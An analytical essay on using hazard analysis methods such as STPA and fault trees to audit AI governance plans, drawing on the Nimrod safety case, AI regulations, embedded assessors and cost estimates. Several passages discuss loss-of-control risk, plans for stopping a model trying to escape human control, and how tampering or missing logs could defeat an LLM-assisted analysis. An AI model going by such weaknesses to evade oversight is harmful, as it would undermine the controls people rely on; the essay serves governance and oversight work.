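So the search had found the fatal hazard, but the people responsible misjudged it. This suggests that traceability alone does not make a plan safer. The Nimrod papers let an inquiry establish afterwards who had left H73 open and who had called it tolerable. Any careful reader of the same papers would have seen before the crash that the analysis was unfinished. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and says this belief turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

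In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticized military safety cases as "paper safety". Several of his complaints could easily apply to a hazard analysis of an AI policy. Consultants who had never seen the aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed, although the crews and engineers there knew the aircraft best.

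Audits did not solve the problem, because auditors tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave noted that a former railway inspector had made the same criticism to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of an AI company could do the same, checking that all 120 questions in an STPA have an answer and a link to a hazard, but not whether the answers are true.

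### When the purpose is reassurance

Some researchers think the problem in the Nimrod case is a general one, not just a result of incompetence. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. They find it in everyday safety work as well as in accidents.

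An auditor can apply this idea by asking what the analysts could have found that would have stopped or changed the plan. If a company has already announced a launch date and nobody can name a finding that would move it, the analysis can't serve as a useful warning and will reassure people whether or not the model is safe.

Expert critique can also give a board false confidence, as easily as an analysis set out in a table can. In another paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) point out that using experts, combining several opinions and following a technique for collecting them all increase people's confidence in a safety analysis. That increase does not show that the judgements deserve the confidence.

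The sociologist Lee Clarke is more pessimistic. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he argued that the disaster plans he studied, for events such as nuclear meltdowns and giant oil spills, had no chance of succeeding but served as symbols of control, and he called them "fantasy documents". In a piece for the book's publisher, University of Chicago Press, he wrote that Valdez, the Alaskan town where the oil pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Reviewing the book, Guillén (2001) notes that even organisations in dangerous fields such as nuclear power and toxic waste often plan unrealistically to reassure people that they can handle an emergency.

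If Clarke is right, a better method may only make a fantasy plan more convincing. AI governance plans are also open to this criticism because they deal with events nobody has experienced. A policy for stopping a model that is trying to escape human control can't draw on past successes. A hazard analyst could expose a fantasy plan by asking who would carry out each step and what they would need to know. But a company that wanted reassurance could choose an analyst who didn't press those questions, and then publish the resulting diagram.

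### Full tables with something missing

Even an honest analyst can produce a complete table that hides a serious mistake. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with the hazard plan of a butcher involved in a food poisoning outbreak. Under a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, food businesses identify the steps where food could become dangerous and set limits for each. The butcher's plan contained untrue statements and claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. It also left out products the butcher had bought in, and mistakes in handling them caused the outbreak. The health officers who inspected the business didn't notice the plan's faults.

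An inspector with a thermometer could have caught the impossible cooling times. The missing products were harder to catch, because an inspector who works through a plan row by row checks only what the plan lists. Similarly, an auditor could have confirmed every entry in the tables for the invented governance plan without noticing that they left out the developer's own staff, who can use the model from day 0.

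Correct arithmetic can also make wrong assumptions harder to notice. In the invented plan, if the developer and the auditor use the same flawed test, an analyst who treats their mistakes as unrelated can multiply the probabilities correctly and still badly underestimate the risk.

So an auditor should probably read the table last, after the statement of what the analysts left out and the list of what they assumed. Those are shorter and more likely to contain a fatal mistake. If an analysis has neither, that omission is its biggest problem.

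### Can challenge and stated limits fix this?

The most common remedy is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. Haddon-Cave recommends an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who argues that a safety case needs one person with the skill to develop it and another with the skill to attack its assumptions. The second is often missing. Kelly also warns that complicated diagrams dazzle people, and that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes in it.

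However, the Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose formal independence was useless because its staff did not read the reports or ask intelligent questions. Challengers need time, knowledge of the system and the power to refuse to sign. A company could test them by putting a few deliberate errors in a draft and seeing whether they notice.

Another remedy is to state the limits of the analysis. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid think anyone writing a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. Carlucci and colleagues follow this advice fairly well by calling their findings exploratory.

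But the ministry accepted the work even though H73 was marked "Open", which clearly stated a limit of the analysis. A stated limit only helps if it has consequences. For instance, a company could forbid anyone to sign off on an analysis while a severe hazard remains unclassified.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want developers to start identifying hazards before training begins and to continue until they retire the system. They complain that many proposed safety cases for advanced AI amount to testing a finished model and reporting that the developer couldn't find a problem. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested. Starting earlier would make paper safety less likely, because people would use the analysis to make decisions that were still easy to change, though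 it wouldn't help much if the company had no intention of changing them.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them, shorten them and write them in-house with the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry rejected risk cases, but its current procedure, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still requires safety cases. Ministries keep a lot of paperwork that isn't useful, so the decision to keep safety cases after such a failure is only mild evidence that they are useful.

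His preference for in-house work is reasonably compatible with the demand for outside scrutiny of AI companies if employees who know how the company really works write the analysis and outsiders then challenge it. Problems arise when consultants write it and employees merely approve it, or when the people who wrote it also choose who will challenge it.

On balance, a documented analysis does make a governance plan easier to audit, though less so than advocates of documentation would like. Readers who are looking for mistakes can find them much more easily in a traceable analysis. But it may be worse than an untidy list of objections for readers who want reassurance, because they could mistake the analysis, unlike the list, for proof that the plan is safe.

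### What the rules require

None of the main current rules for advanced AI requires a named method of hazard analysis. The closest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. To find others, they must list possible risks, analyse their characteristics and decide which are systemic (roughly, able to cause large-scale harm). They must then write scenarios for each systemic risk and model it with methods that are at least state of the art. STPA or a fault tree could meet this requirement, but so could a much looser method, and an auditor would have to argue about what counts as state of the art.

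The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing systemic risks within the company. This is directly relevant to Carlucci and colleagues' finding that some duties had no named owner. The Code asks for outside evaluation, with some exceptions, but this mainly concerns the model, so an evaluator can test the model thoroughly without learning who is allowed to switch it off.

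California's SB 53 is less specific about how to search for risks. It requires large developers to have a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside assessors and govern themselves internally, but it lets them choose the method. Two other provisions may matter more to an auditor. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that makes them could face a penalty. It also lets developers redact published documents to protect things such as trade secrets and security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

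This resembles the proposed division between public indicators and confidential data, except that the law doesn't appoint an auditor to read the full version. Carlucci and colleagues also observe that current regulation doesn't generally require companies to disclose how their safeguards perform over time. They add that neither SB 53 nor the EU rules define loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

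The next US deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As reported, the commitments specify who must be in place and by when, but not a method for finding hazards. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to choose their own criteria or use the company's.

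The new standards would not have to require STPA, because a rule that named one method could easily encourage the form-filling that Haddon-Cave described. One of Mylius's recommendations, that developers publish which method they use, would be a good minimum. An auditor cannot check OpenAI's claim to use "a variety of structured processes", whereas a company that named its procedure would have to show that it had followed it.

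### What embedded assessors can check

Assessors who work inside a company can answer many of the questions that public documents leave open. They could count the exceptions to an access policy, time the response to an alert, or ask several on-duty engineers who has the authority to pause a model. If the engineers disagreed, the verdict on that requirement would change from unknown to violated.

How much these assessors can do depends on the terms of their access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. They should be able to see how people actually work, which Carlucci and colleagues could not. The four organisations embedded at OpenAI each work within an agreed scope, and the announced subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor testing the monitoring may therefore never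 find out who has to report an incident to the regulator.

Both companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. These controls are reasonable for security details, but they make it hard for readers to tell whether an assessor found nothing, wasn't allowed to look, or had to leave something out.

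Assessors could reduce this problem by publishing the full list of requirements with a verdict for each, and marking those outside their scope as unchecked. The list would reveal little that could help an attacker. Readers could also see whether the assessors had examined the whole plan or only the parts the company had invited them to see.

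## What does hazard analysis cost, and when is it worth doing?

A hazard analysis can take from about 25 hours to several months of staff time, and the short ones seem to give much more benefit per hour. A full analysis is probably worth doing only when a plan gives specific powers to specific bodies and a failure would be hard to undo. Most of the published figures come from Google, which began using STPA in 2020. They cover software and one training programme, so they are only a rough guide to how long analysing a governance plan would take.

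### What Google spent

Mylius argues that STPA takes less work than its reputation suggests, citing a Google pilot study that two engineers worked on part-time for five months. A 2021 report by Tim Falzone, who leads STPA analyses at Google, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, estimates that the same work done at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Given their roles, neither is a neutral judge. The estimate also relies on hindsight, because the incidents had apparently already happened when it was made.

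The pilot's cost depends on what "part-time" means. Over five months (roughly 105 working days), two engineers would have spent about 105 person-days working half-time, or about 42 working one day a week each. But major outages are so expensive for a company with billions of users that preventing one would probably have paid for the pilot.

Later analyses seem to have been quicker. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google reported "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and hundreds of ways that some of the company's most complex systems could fail. They describe the impacts as wide-ranging, so some were presumably minor.

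The most precise figures are for a small system that puts road closures on Google Maps. In Google's 2025 podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes asking its developers for an hour and a half after colleagues had already reviewed and approved the design. The first session found three flaws, and the developers asked for more sessions. After about 27 hours of work, five engineers had found seven flaws in total and fixed them all, which only required rewriting the design document. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, give the figure as 26 hours and estimate that the problems would have taken months to fix if they had been found after launch.

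One flaw the reviewers had missed was in how the system added closures to its map. It compared each new list of closures with the previous list and added only the new ones. If it failed to add a closure, that closure would be on both lists at the next comparison, so the system would never add it. Drivers could end up in the middle of a parade even though every component had worked as designed.

Seven flaws in 27 hours is about four hours per flaw, including the time to fix it. This is impressive, but the colleagues who approved the apparently simple design presumably spent less than 27 hours on it. The total may not include the time of Theo Klein, who had by then been working on STPA for two years.

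Google's closest equivalent to a governance plan was a programme that selects training materials on generative AI for the company's divisions. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) describe how two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about an hour a week analysing it for four months, or about 50 hours in total. They call the result accurate but "not exhaustive". The analysis clarified people's responsibilities and led to recommendations such as stronger support from leaders, though an experienced manager could probably have suggested that one without the analysis.

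For comparison, the two London hospital teams that used FMEA spent 84 person-hours in meetings between them.

| Analysis | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's STPA pilot | About 42 to 105 person-days | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
| Road closures on Google Maps | 26 or 27 hours, including repairs | Seven design flaws |
| Google's training programme | About 50 hours | Clearer responsibilities and some management changes |
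| Two hospital FMEAs | 84 hours of meetings | 83 different ways to fail |

The hospital teams seem the most efficient, taking about an hour per failure found. But they missed the hospitals' most commonly reported type of incident, so finding failures quickly is not by itself a strong reason to use a method.

### What the hours leave out

Most people need training to run an STPA, and training doesn't always turn them into analysts. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes how Google tried to teach the method. It started with a class of 40 people in 2021, then tried a two-day workshop on drawing control structures. Two days was too short, mainly because people struggled to choose the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. Registration filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered attended, and most attendees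 never tried STPA on their own systems.

If 20 people attend a three-day workshop and two of them go on to run an analysis, the training takes 30 person-days per new analyst, about nine times as many as the whole road-closure project took. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. A policy expert would presumably need longer, or have to hire a facilitator.

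Google has kept funding work on STPA, which is mild evidence that it finds the method worthwhile. Its engineers were still teaching STPA at an industry conference in March 2026, according to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026). But on its own overview page, Google describes itself as "exploring" the accident theory behind STPA, which suggests that using the method isn't yet routine there.

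The people who read an analysis may need training too. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated how its staff could learn to review STPAs from the companies it regulates, the project included six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum, according to MIT. An AI regulator that required STPA would have to pay for something similar, or its staff would end up checking only that the tables were filled in.

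Analysts also need access to insiders, whose time is easy to overlook because someone else pays for it. For *System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges* (2023), Leveson and colleagues at MIT interviewed fifty people to study how US agencies, laboratories and hospitals share test results. A national AI plan could easily involve as many organisations, and some might refuse to take part.

The laboratory study identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causes but made 12 main recommendations, so sorting them must have taken a lot of work. At ten minutes each, 300 scenarios take 50 hours to review, as long as the entire analysis of Google's training programme. The MIT team at NASA sorted its list by urgency, but Theo Klein ranks scenarios by the number of ways they could happen and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing them. This makes sense for software but would be risky for a governance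 plan. Missing clauses would go to the top of the list because they cost little to add, and an agency that lacks the courage to act would go to the bottom. It would be safer to compare costs only among weaknesses of similar severity.

Updating an analysis can take a little time or a lot. Mylius expects companies to reuse much of an analysis for other threats and products, and suggests that they could share ready-made components. This seems reasonable for developers with similar safeguards. But Anthropic revised its policy several times between February and July 2026. If an analysis took 20 days and each revision added two, five revisions would add 10 days, half the original time. A revision that changed who reports to whom could require the analyst to redraw most of the control structure.

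Finally, a finding can do more harm to a company than the expense of the analysis. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) collected the views of specialists from aviation regulators and NASA, who said that companies are reluctant to bring better methods to regulators because new concerns could delay certification. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to write down that nobody has the authority to stop its model, if a regulator or a court could later read it.

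The same specialists called existing aviation methods "heavy and burdensome" and hoped STPA would reduce costs. It could save money where it replaces an older formal method. An AI company that now relies on workshops and comments from experts has no such method to replace, so hazard analysis would be an extra expense.

### How language models change the sum

Mylius hopes language models will take over part of the work. STPA breaks an analysis into small, well-defined tasks, such as listing the ways a single order could come too late, and records the links between them so people can check the results. Mylius concedes that other systematic methods do this too, and cites Graydon and Lehman, who concluded in 2025 that using models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until further research shows that it works.

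*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a free program in which language models carry out several STPA tasks. It reports that the program was highly accurate and saved time when tested on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. Today's models are much better than those of March 2025, so the test probably understates what they can do. But a drafter mostly wants to know what people missed, and matching a finished human analysis doesn't show that a model can find that.

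Language models have also helped with research on AI governance. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues used them for all three methods. For STECA, a model helped read the developer's concept of operations and check findings against the sources, and the researchers reviewed its output. For STPA, one model instance drafted possible causes for each unsafe control action, and a separate instance grouped them into types. For FRAM, a model suggested how activities depend on each other and what patterns might result.

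The researchers warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider, and they present their lists as candidates. Grouping is a particular worry because a cause that the first instance never drafted can't appear in any group. If both instances run the same model, they may also miss the same causes.

The tools can fail in other ways. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a program that uses a language model to perform STPA. It identifies hazards including unlogged requests to the model, changes to the tool's governing rules between runs, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A company analysing its own safety framework would have a motive to do this, though it could mislead a human analyst in the same way. Missing logs are a problem more specific to the tools, and they would destroy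 the audit trail, which is one of the main reasons to pay for a hazard analysis.

As an invented example, suppose a full analysis takes 100 person-days: 20 for interviews and the control structure, 50 for drafting unsafe actions and their causes, and 30 for checking and sorting. A model that cuts the drafting to 5 days reduces the total to 55. But if it also drafts three times as many scenarios and people check them all, checking and sorting take 90 days and the total rises to 115. The saving depends on how much human checking remains, so a test that reports only how quickly a model fills in the tables leaves out most of the work.

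Models also reduce the work needed for unstructured critique. If a critique used to take 10 person-days and a model reduces that to 5, hazard analysis at 55 person-days still takes 11 times as much work. A company could also ask a model for fifty separate critiques from different points of view, such as those of a regulator, a rival company or a thief. A fair comparison would therefore give both approaches the same model, computing budget and number of hours for people to check the output.

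### A break-even example

Suppose a governance plan has already had 10 person-days of critique, and its sponsor can pay for 100 more person-days of work, either as one hazard analysis or as ten more critiques of 10 person-days each. The sponsor wants to know how much each option costs per additional important weakness that gets fixed. All the figures below are invented.

The 100 days of hazard analysis include training, interviews and sorting. Suppose the analysis finds 40 real weaknesses that the first critics missed, a quarter of them are important, and the drafters fix 60% of the important ones because many need only a new clause. The analysis then leads to 40 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 6 important fixes, or about 17 days of work per fix.

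Suppose the first extra critique finds six new weaknesses. Half are important, because critics tend to focus on big problems, but the drafters fix only 40% of those because big problems are harder to solve. That makes 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 fixes, at about 8 days each, which is half the time the hazard analysis takes per fix.

Later critics will repeat some of what earlier ones wrote, so suppose each critique finds *r* times as many new weaknesses as the one before, where *r* is less than 1. Ten extra critiques then find 6 × (1 − *r*¹⁰) ÷ (1 − *r*) new weaknesses.

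| How to spend 100 days | New real weaknesses | Important | Important and fixed | Days per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 40 | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Ten critiques, *r* = 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 2.4 | 42 |
| Ten critiques, *r* = 0.8 | 27 | 13 | 5.4 | 19 |
| Ten critiques, *r* = 0.9 | 39 | 20 | 7.8 | 13 |

The two options break even when *r* is about 0.83, so the answer depends mainly on how quickly critics start repeating each other. The two conference committees' disagreement suggests that different experts notice different things, which favours hiring more critics. But critics of AI policy often come from the same few organisations and read each other's work, so ten of them might all complain about self-reporting. A sponsor could raise *r* by choosing people with different backgrounds, such as a lawyer who drafts regulations, a former inspector and somebody who has negotiated for a technology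 company.

The sponsor can split the 100 days between critiques and hazard analysis. If *r* is 0.8, each of the first four extra critiques takes fewer days per fix than the hazard analysis, and the fifth takes more. If *r* is 0.5, the second extra critique already takes as many days per fix as the analysis. This suggests commissioning a few more critiques before a full hazard analysis, although the new critics would also find some of the 40 weaknesses and so reduce what the analysis adds.

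A partial hazard analysis could be more worthwhile than either. If the first 20 days produced half of the six fixes, those three would take about 7 days each, less than the first extra critique, while the remaining three would take 27 days each. Google's experience offers some support for this. Theo Klein says the company's teams rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first 20%. But teams that stop there can't know how much they would have found in the rest.

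The table also gives all fixes equal value. If *r* is 0.8, the critics do better once their fixes are worth 12% more on average than the hazard analyst's. That could easily happen if one critic persuades the drafters to give the agency a duty to act.

Mylius argues that spending should be proportional to the harm a failure could cause. By that standard, even 42 days per fix would be justified for a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reason to spend more on reviewing such plans, but it supports hiring more critics as much as it supports hazard analysis. When the stakes are that high, the main limit may be the small number of people who understand both AI and regulation, and the sponsor should care more about their hours than about the money.

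### Which plans repay the work

Hazard analysis works best on plans that name actors, powers and deadlines. For example, California requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, so an analyst can ask who sends the report, what they need to know first, and what happens if they miss the deadline. An analyst has almost nothing to examine in a plan that only urges developers to act responsibly. A gap analysis of that plan would produce the same finding for every requirement, namely that no one is assigned to meet it.

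The first step can still be useful for a vague plan because it takes so little time. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, says that when analysts ask a team what its system is for, the team is often silent. An hour spent asking the drafters which losses they want to prevent might reveal that they disagree, and they should settle that before anyone draws a diagram.

Structure also helps more when several bodies share a duty. The laboratory study found that oversight was split between agencies and that it was unclear who was accountable for exchanges of data. A critic from one agency might never notice such a gap. Structure helps less with a two-page policy for a single team, because one careful reader can keep all of it in mind.

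Whether hazard analysis is worth doing also depends on whether people could learn from a failure and put it right. Google gives many of its services an "error budget", an amount of failure it will tolerate. Falzone and Treynor Sloss recommend STPA for losses such as privacy breaches, where the acceptable number is zero. Governance plans can have both kinds of failure. An agency can correct a confusing reporting form after the first complaints, but no order can bring back the copies of a dangerous model once a developer has published it for anyone to download.

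A hazard analysis can be much easier to justify when it will be reused. If 20 legislatures adopt versions of the same model law, a 100-day analysis works out to 5 days of work for each, plus the time to check local differences. A traceable analysis is also more useful for a plan that outsiders will audit every year than for one that a committee will read once.

A plan that changes every week is a poor candidate for a full analysis, because the tables will be out of date before anyone finishes checking them. But this is also when the plan is easiest to change. Google's developers could fix seven flaws easily because they had not yet built the system. A drafter can move a deadline in an afternoon, whereas amending a law may take years. The best compromise is probably a short analysis of an early draft, followed by a fuller one once the drafters have agreed on who has which powers.

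Hazard analysis is least useful when people disagree about something other than how the plan works. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in twenty could agree on every box and arrow in a control structure and still disagree about whether to adopt the plan. An analysis of a pause can list the deaths it might prevent and the benefits it might delay, but it can't determine how to weigh them. It also can't show whether a legislature will fund the agency a plan requires. The money would be better spent on forecasters, negotiators and people who know the legislature.

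### A small version

A small version for a governance plan could combine gap analysis with STPA's four questions about the most important powers. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a plan for AI. Google's work on its training programme suggests a budget of about 50 hours for three people, at least one of whom should have run an STPA before. They would work as follows:

1. List the losses the plan should prevent, including those from too much caution, and turn them into safety requirements.
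2. For each requirement, write down who is responsible, which clause gives them the power to act, when they must act and what information they receive. Leave a blank wherever the plan doesn't specify.
3. Choose the three powers that could do the most irreversible harm if someone used them badly or not at all.
4. For each of these powers, ask how its use could be missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
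5. For each serious answer, look for a cause in the decision itself, in the information behind it, in the way the order travels, and in the body that has to carry it out.
6. Record which powers and institutions the analysis left out.

Three powers produce 12 questions in the fourth step, compared with 120 for a plan with 30 control actions. If half of the 12 answers are serious, the fifth step adds 24 more questions. Three people can discuss all 36 properly in a few meetings.

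It is worth spending extra time on the information a system receives. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that engineers at Google often understand how a system acts better than how it gets the information it acts on. In 2021, an automatic program at Google received too low a figure for a critical service's use of computing resources, and scheduled a cut to the service's allowance. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice of it. When the cut took effect, there was a major outage. A waiting period in a governance plan can have the same flaw if nobody tells the agency that the period has begun.

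In the invented plan with four rules, the team would probably choose to examine three actions: deploying a model, ordering a pause and lifting a pause. It would then find that a dangerous model could be in use for 37 days, that the plan gives nobody the power to end a pause, and that it doesn't require notice of deployment. The team would probably miss that the developer and the auditor use the same test, which only the fault tree revealed.

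### Which method first

Starting with critics makes sense because they are cheap and may show that the plan rests on a false belief, in which case there is no reason to analyse its deadlines. The critics should write their comments separately. The people doing the gap analysis should not see those comments until they have finished, or the overlap between the lists can't be used to estimate how much everyone has missed.

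The four questions come next. A fault tree is worth adding if the plan relies on two safeguards to back each other up. FMEA suits a routine that staff will repeat many times, such as handling incident reports, and the team can leave out the priority numbers. Role-play should wait until the drafters have repaired the obvious gaps. Otherwise the players will spend the game inventing missing rules instead of looking for ways around the existing ones.

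Carlucci and colleagues recommend a similar progression for their own methods, starting with STECA, then STPA, then FRAM. But they ran all three in parallel and want future researchers to test the order. FRAM probably belongs last in any case, because it needs evidence of how people work, and a new plan has none until it has been in force for some months.

The critics should then meet again to look for flaws in the finished analysis, starting with the list of what it left out. If they raise something serious, the team can examine another power in the same way. If two meetings in a row turn up nothing that would make the drafters change the plan, the team should probably stop, even if some of the table is still empty.
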